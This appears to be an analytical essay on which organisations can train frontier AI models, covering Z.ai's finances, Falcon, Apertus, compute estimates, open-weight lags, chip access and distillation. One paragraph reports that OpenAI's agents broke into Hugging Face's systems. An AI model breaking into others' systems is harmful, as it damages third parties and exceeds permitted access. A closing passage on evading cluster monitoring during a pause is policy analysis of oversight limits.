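In six months, the company spent about $317 million on research and development at the exchange rate of the time, more than twice what it earned. GLM-130B's final training run cost about $1.1 million, assuming a dollar per GPU-hour. The larger figure includes salaries and many other expenses, but no university group could afford a comparable amount.

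Z.ai's sales were growing very fast, however. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* puts annual recurring revenue at $1.6 billion by the end of August. Companies usually calculate this figure by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, which would mean about $133 million a month, nearly as much as Z.ai earned in the first half of the year. Customers will evidently pay for a model whose weights are free, and most prefer paying for access to running it themselves. Z.ai about doubled its average API price during the year.

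Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* reports that Z.ai raised about $4 billion by selling shares in July and another $5 billion in September, with 60 per cent of the September money intended for research on new models and automated training. Investors paid HK$1,588 a share in July but only HK$714 in September. Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) points out that half-year revenue was about 30 per cent below analysts' forecasts, and that Z.ai lacks the resources of Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba. The company blames a shortage of computing power for poor service at busy times, and now runs more of its models on Chinese chips. It was still near the frontier in late 2026, but depended on continued investment.

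### BigScience breaks up and Europe trains smaller models

BigScience was a year-long workshop, and it ended roughly on schedule. After releasing BLOOM and the fine-tuned BLOOMZ, it had no employer to keep the engineers together, no income, and no further right to use the Jean Zay supercomputer.

Hugging Face continued with open collaboration but turned to smaller models. It organised BigCode with the American software company ServiceNow, and in May 2023 the project released StarCoder, a programming model with 15.5 billion parameters. Hugging Face's own SmolLM3, released in 2025, has 3 billion. The company makes money from hosting and tools, so it benefits when others release large models and has little reason to train one. Its site hosts both of Meta's open Muse models.

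French public computing also went to smaller projects. A group led by the software company Linagora used the Jean Zay supercomputer to train Lucie, a model with 7 billion parameters. The group opened a chatbot based on Lucie in January 2025 and closed it within days, after users shared absurd answers, including one about cows' eggs. Meta had also withdrawn its demo of Galactica within days.

The closest successor to BLOOM is Apertus, which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released on 2 September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers promise access to the training data and recipes as well as the weights, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, whereas BigScience could not share all its text. They trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, using 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with 40 per cent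 of the tokens not in English, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *About Apertus*.

| | BLOOM | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 176 | 70 |
| Training tokens (billions) | 366 | 15,000 |
| Tokens per parameter | 2.1 | 214 |
| Training compute, 6ND (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Languages | 46 | over 1,000 |
| Share of text not in English | about 70% | 40% |

Public projects in Europe seem to have shrunk since 2022 in parameter count, but the compute used by the largest grew sixteenfold. Apertus was also trained on about 6 trillion tokens in languages other than English, more than twenty times as many as BLOOM, although those tokens made up a smaller share of its training text.

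Apertus took almost as much compute as GLM-5's initial training, yet nobody ranks it near the frontier. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) calls it the most powerful open-source language model ever released by a public institution, which is a much narrower claim. GLM-5 is newer, its 744 billion parameters can store far more, and Z.ai post-trained it extensively. The Swiss team also trained only on text whose use complied with the owners' wishes and the law. A public supercomputer can therefore supply enough compute for a respectable model, but compute was not the main thing Apertus lacked. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announced an updated version, so the Swiss project, unlike BigScience, has continued past its first release.

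Other European public projects stayed smaller. The Spanish Salamandra family goes up to 40 billion parameters and EuroLLM, which the European Union supports, to 22 billion. South Korea instead lent processors to competing teams led by companies. One of these companies, SK Telecom, trained a sparse model with 519 billion parameters. The government eliminated Naver, which had built the 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA in 2021, in the first round for reusing a component of Alibaba's Qwen models.

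### Falcon gets smaller

TII never trained another model as large as Falcon-180B. Falcon 2, in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and Falcon 3 later that year had at most 10 billion. Its largest model since then is the 34-billion-parameter version of Falcon-H1, from 2025. An Arabic series based on Falcon-H1 also has at most 34 billion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *TII’s Latest Falcon-H1 Tops the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard*.

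The training runs did not shrink as much as the models. TII trained the largest Falcon-H1 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly the same as for Falcon-180B two years earlier. TII put that compute into a model that far more people could run. But Meta had used ten times as much for Llama 3.1 405B in the meantime, so TII had fallen behind in training compute.

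TII also lost the people who had trained Falcon-180B. Launay, Pannier and Hesslow left in 2023 to found Adaptive ML, which helps businesses adapt existing open models, and took much of TII's expertise in large models with them.

A lack of money is not a convincing explanation, because Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has bought stakes in American AI developers, including OpenAI, and the state-linked company G42 is building a huge data centre that OpenAI will use. The emirate seems to have decided that its money was better spent on a share of frontier AI than on trying to develop it at a research institute.

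TII has meanwhile taken up Arabic, which it neglected in Falcon-180B. Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model from October 2026, specialises in the Emirati dialect. It scored 84.83 per cent on a test of everyday expressions, heritage and poetry, higher than every Arabic and multilingual open model in the comparison, according to Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages*. In WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026), TII's chief researcher Hakim Hacid said that the Falcon models show how to develop advanced AI "without requiring vast computing resources". That is true of dialects and document scanning, but in 2023 TII had compared its model with GPT-4.

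### The other trainers

Yandex had the most difficult time. Export controls cut it off from new Nvidia chips in 2022, and in July 2024 its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian investors. The Russian company still develops YandexGPT for its search engine and assistant, but the version whose weights it released in 2025 has 8 billion parameters, and it used the weights of Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for training a larger one. The former parent renamed itself Nebius and now rents out GPUs. It is also one of the companies that host Muse Spark Open, a model from another organisation behind the wave.

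Inspur, which makes servers, continued its Yuan series with a sparse 40-billion-parameter model in 2024 and Yuan 3.0 Ultra, which has about a trillion parameters, in 2026. The US had put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023. Independent tests are rare, so it is hard to tell how good the models are.

After PanGu-α, Huawei continued developing large models largely without Peng Cheng Laboratory. In 2025 it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion parameters, on its own Ascend chips. It later released the weights, which it had not done with the 200-billion-parameter PanGu-α. Huawei wants customers for its chips, and a large model that runs well on them is good advertising.

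BAAI repeated the FLM-101B experiment on a larger scale. With the state-owned China Telecom, it grew a model from 52 billion to 102 billion and then to a trillion parameters, and published the result in 2024. As with FLM-101B, the full-sized model was trained on only a small part of the text. BAAI has since put more effort into software, search tools and models for images and video.

Nvidia began publishing large open models regularly only in 2024. After Nemotron-4 340B, it announced the Nemotron 3 series in December 2025 and published much of the training data. The largest version has about 500 billion parameters. Nvidia's motive resembles Huawei's, since people who adopt its models are likely to run them on its GPUs.

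### What the organisations near the frontier had

Google and Meta pay for training out of advertising revenue and own enormous numbers of processors. They also employ enough people to keep going when staff leave, as happened at Meta. Z.ai has much less income, but it has had a stable core of researchers since before GLM-130B, a product to sell, and investors willing to cover its losses. BigScience had none of these things after 2022. TII had a rich sponsor, but it rented its processors and lost the core of its team. Yandex had revenue and engineers but could not buy processors.

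Ten cases cannot establish that an organisation needs revenue or investors, processors and staff to stay close to the frontier. Google and Meta had all of them, so their histories do not show which mattered. Some of these advantages may also result from staying close to the frontier. Z.ai, for example, could raise $9 billion in 2026 because it already had a good model. Several organisations may not have been trying to stay there. Hugging Face and TII turned to other work, and nobody knows how they would have fared with another large model. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in 2025 even though the company had more money and processors than almost anyone.

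The organisations that joined the leaders without taking part in the wave are a better test of whether a large early release mattered. Anthropic, which developed some of the strongest models of late 2026, has never released the weights of its Claude models. Among the developers of open models, these newcomers had released nothing above 100 billion parameters by the end of 2023:

- DeepSeek started in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which had already built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, ten times as many as Meta used for OPT-175B. Its largest model that year had 67 billion parameters.
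- Alibaba had announced the 10-trillion-parameter M6-10T in 2021 without releasing it. The largest of its Qwen models in 2023 had 72 billion parameters, and it released one with 110 billion the following April.
- Moonshot AI, founded in Beijing in 2023, released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. Zaobao names its successor, Kimi K3, among the models that raised the standard Z.ai had to meet in 2026.
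- Mistral AI, founded in Paris in 2023, has released Mistral Large 4, which also has a trillion parameters.

Two of these newcomers owed much to people who had worked on the earlier models. Two of Mistral's founders had co-written Meta's LLaMA paper and another had co-written DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. The company soon hired Teven Le Scao, first author of the BLOOM paper. France thus eventually gained a developer of very large open models, but one funded by private investors. Moonshot's founder, Zhilin Yang, had studied at Tsinghua and co-written the 2021 paper that introduced the blank-filling method used in GLM-130B.

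## How many organisations can train a frontier model in 2026

Between one and a dozen organisations can train a frontier model in 2026, depending on the threshold used. The thresholds in the table are based on training compute and on score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number.

| Measure | Developers that met it | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP | 1, perhaps 2 | Mid-2025 |
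| A model within 5 points of the best on the index | At least 4 | May 2026 |
| A model within 10 points of the best on the index | At least 7 | May 2026 |
| A model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP | 12 | Mid-2025 |

In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ranked first on Epoch AI's index, with 159 points. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model at 155 or above, and Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) each had one at 150 to 152. The original GPT-4 scored 126. Counts of organisations based on the index are minimums, because Epoch scores only models with enough public test results.

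### Counting by training compute

Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and popular downloads for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about 32 times as much as GPT-3. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By about mid-2025 Epoch had found 33 such models, and it could not rule out another 22. Seven of the 12 developers were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection) and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei). The other two were France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

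A developer that has trained one such model cannot necessarily train the next. Inflection passed the 100-billion-parameter threshold in 2023 but lost most of its staff to Microsoft the following year.

Where developers had published the size of a model and its training text, Epoch could calculate the compute directly. For many closed models, it had to estimate compute from test scores. It fitted a curve of score against compute for models whose compute was known, then read off the compute that matched the closed model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus, listed at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, could therefore easily have used only 7 × 10^24, which would put it below the threshold.

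This method tends to overestimate the compute of developers with unusually good training methods, since they need less compute to reach a given score. Epoch tried to correct for this by fitting the curve only to relatively efficient models, but its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was still 4.6 times too high.

Only two models on the list exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Claude figure speculative and gives a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26.

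In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. An older, weaker Claude model may well have stayed below 10^26 too, which would leave xAI as the only developer above that level in mid-2025.

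The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a forum thread about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

Compute is also a poor guide to who has the best models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are missing from Epoch's list because they trained their models with less than 10^25 FLOP. Zhipu is on it because of GLM-4, from January 2024, but its far better GLM-4.7, from December 2025, used only 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, too little to qualify. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored about the same on the index as xAI's Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used an estimated 86 times as much compute. Even if the Grok estimate is five times too high, Grok 4 still used about 17 times as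 much.

Post-training explains part of this. Kaplan compared Anthropic's models by their loss before post-training. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 12 points lower.

Developers also had practical reasons not to keep enlarging their pretraining runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's view that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months in 2025, when OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

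This makes older projections look high. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. One developer can account for several of these models. The central projection assumes the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the true number of models is nearer the conservative figure, though nobody outside the companies can check.

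### How far open-weight models trail

Several developers just behind the leaders publish their weights, so the lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how far ahead the leaders are. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured this lag for cyber skills, and Epoch has measured it for cyber skills and general ability. The last two rows of the table come from a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks.

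| What was compared | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Benchmarks with public questions | Mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months |
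| Benchmarks with private questions | Mid-2026 | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI calculated its two general figures differently. For the October 2025 figure, it measured how long after the best closed model an open model reached each level of the index, then averaged these lags. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. An open model counted as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored a point lower.

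For the 2026 figure, Epoch took the best open model available on each day of the period and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Four months is well inside the interval for October 2025, so these figures do not show that the gap widened.

The gap looks larger when measured in points. It averaged 8 points in the first five months of 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

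The analysis of 17 benchmarks set target scores on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each target. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reached several targets 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, or adjust it until its score on them rises. Both are much harder with private questions. Open models lag further behind on private questions, which suggests that their developers do more of this than developers of closed models.

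The private tests probably measure ability better, but they may exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower the score. Benchmarks also tend to include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early result.

The cyber figures depend on the tasks chosen. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long exercises. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's cyber figure is for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch found a similar lag, about seven months, on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

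The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cyber skills. GLM-5.2 could still be only four months behind, because the lag is the time since the best closed models were at its level, however much they have improved since. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen. An open model that matches the February frontier in June is four months behind regardless of the size of those jumps.

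### What unreleased models hide

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that were still unreleased in early December. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. The November model is therefore the frontier for judging which organisations can train a frontier model.

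Open-weight developers hold models back too, as Z.ai did for a time with GLM-5.3. But they depend on releases to attract users, so they probably have less in reserve.

A lag of a given number of months also represents a larger gap in capabilities when progress is faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an investigation of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. The investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Including more of the internal models raised the estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If that is right, a four-month lag in late 2026 represents about as much progress as an eight-month lag did in early 2025.

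### Why 23 months then and four months now are different measures

The 23 months between GPT-3 and OPT-175B run from the publication of one model to the release of a copy, and few developers were trying to make one. Epoch's 2026 lags measure the time since the best closed model was last no better than the open one. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that followers now catch up six times as fast.

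That question gives a much shorter lag for May 2022. OPT-175B was about as good as the GPT-3 of 2020, and arguably no developer had announced a clearly better general model in English until Microsoft and Nvidia presented Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021. The lag would then be about seven months, because the public frontier had hardly moved for more than a year. Counting instead from a closed model to the first open model that matched it gives 14 to 16 months for GPT-4 and about four for o1. Open models have caught up faster by that measure, but the sample is tiny, and o1 was easier to match than GPT-4 because much of what was new in it was post-training.

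### Efficiency helps the leaders too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) explains why more organisations can reach a given level of performance while the leaders stay ahead. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching that level falls and more developers can afford it, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements let every developer get more performance from its existing budget, which it calls the performance effect. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and others follow as the cost falls.

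A simple model shows how long the others would have to wait. Suppose that a follower has 1/R of the leader's compute, that both use equally good methods, and that these methods get g times more efficient each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after:

t = ln R ÷ ln g years

If efficiency triples every year, an organisation with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 2.1 years to match what the leader can train today. In that time the leader also becomes ten times more efficient, even if it buys no more chips.

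The record since 2023 supports the access effect. In August 2022 there were about 14 GPT-3-class models. By May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models of all kinds above the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with about a quarter of the compute. Epoch projects a similar pattern for the future. In its central scenario, 235 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but developers will release only 11 models that year with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

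Followers have caught up faster than the formula predicts. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it, which is inside the margin of error. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. With efficiency tripling each year, the formula predicts a lag of 2.2 years. If the estimate for GPT-5 is five times too high, the predicted lag falls to about nine months, which is close to the lag on private benchmarks. Faster efficiency gains would shorten it further, as would learning from the leader's published methods or from its model's answers.

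The best-funded developers have also not always had the best models. xAI trained with more compute than any other developer in Epoch's data, but it did not have the highest-scoring model in 2026. Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument holds better for the leaders as a group than for their ranking.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025 as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

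| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta's frontier laboratory | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

One training run needs only a small part of this. If an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak, then training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes:

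10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which dozens of companies and many governments could pay. If Anthropic can train frontier models for less, the cost of the final run no longer stops most of these organisations from training one.

Developers need the chips more for the work before the final run than for the run itself. According to Epoch, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments. Developers use such experiments to find the methods that make a run below 10^26 FLOP good enough, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, enough for some 350 final runs at $140 million each, although about half of its 2025 capacity served customers. A newcomer with $140 million but no newer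 methods could at best match last year's model.

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting makes it easier for new developers to enter the field, but it also gives governments a way to control who can train a frontier model.

Earlier US controls covered the sale of chips to China, so Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented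 chips abroad entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

Moonshot has a stake in how governments see the rule, and two weeks is too short a time to judge its effects. If the company released a model every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be about three months older on average, though another developer's release could fill the gap. The rule is more likely to make Chinese developers lag further behind than to remove them from the count. Huawei had trained a model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on its own chips by 2025, but Chinese chips are scarcer and slower.

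### Copying from stronger models

A developer can also save on research by distilling a competitor's stronger model. Training on that model's answers transfers some of what it learned in post-training, without the trial and error. Anyone with API access can collect the answers, so the developer doesn't need the model's weights.

Distillation can help more developers get close to the frontier, but it is much less useful for passing it, because the copied answers are only as good as the model that wrote them. Leaders can also prevent distillation by withholding their best models, which hides part of their lead, or by blocking customers who seem to be collecting training data.

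If distillation accounts for much of the followers' speed, there are fewer independent developers at the frontier than the index suggests. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai could then stay within ten points of the best models only while others built those models and sold access to them. No public evidence shows how much of their performance comes from copying. Z.ai and Moonshot also have experienced researchers and methods of their own.

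### Whether it is better to have many developers

The case against having many developers is that they would find it harder to agree to slow down. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and that each company not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but warned that developers could game the loss or get round the limit with more post-training. Even a perfect measure would bind only the companies that adopted it, and the others could use the delay to catch up.

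Small training runs would also make an international agreement harder to enforce. backslashN cites a proposal called Plan A, which would make advances in training methods public because governments would monitor every computer cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters become dangerous. A third user in the thread concluded that a pause therefore could not last as long as the plan assumed.

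Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. The 32,000 chips for such a run would draw about 45 megawatts with their cooling and other equipment, which is hard to hide. But a patient group could use 8,000 chips for a year, and each further gain in efficiency would reduce the number of chips needed. Monitoring can therefore only delay a secret project, and by less than people thought before Kaplan's disclosure.

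A slowdown does not need the agreement of everyone who can train a large model. Four or five companies are at the frontier, and if they paused together, the followers would need months to catch up. They might need longer than the measured lags, because they would have no newer models to copy. Developers less than a year behind limit how long such a pause could last, and there are far fewer of them than organisations with $140 million.

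Companies also use the number of competitors to justify their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that when there are "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", how they build it matters a great deal, so a careful company should be among the leaders and set an example. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing to the front Anthropic induces others to race. On this view, the leaders' decisions partly determine the number of developers, so they cannot use that number as an excuse.

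The case for having many developers is that they limit each other's power. A company with the only strong model could charge what it liked, refuse customers, or give one government an advantage over all others. Open weights are an especially strong protection because nobody can withdraw them. They can also help defend against attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more.

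Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated. He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also strip the safeguards from an open model. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly cover only certain closed models, and not open models, whose developers can't correct a mistake after release.

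How well the followers check the leaders' power depends on the kind of power. A model that is six months behind is good enough for most business uses, so it limits what the leaders can charge. It does much less to check a company or government that uses a better, unreleased model to find security flaws or speed up its own research, where a few months can be decisive. The dangers of wide access do not depend on who is ahead, because once an open model can write working attacks, everyone who downloads it can use it to write them.

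Having more developers also does little to spread power if they all depend on the same suppliers. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose their place at the frontier if a few cloud companies stopped renting to them, and several of those companies sell their own models.
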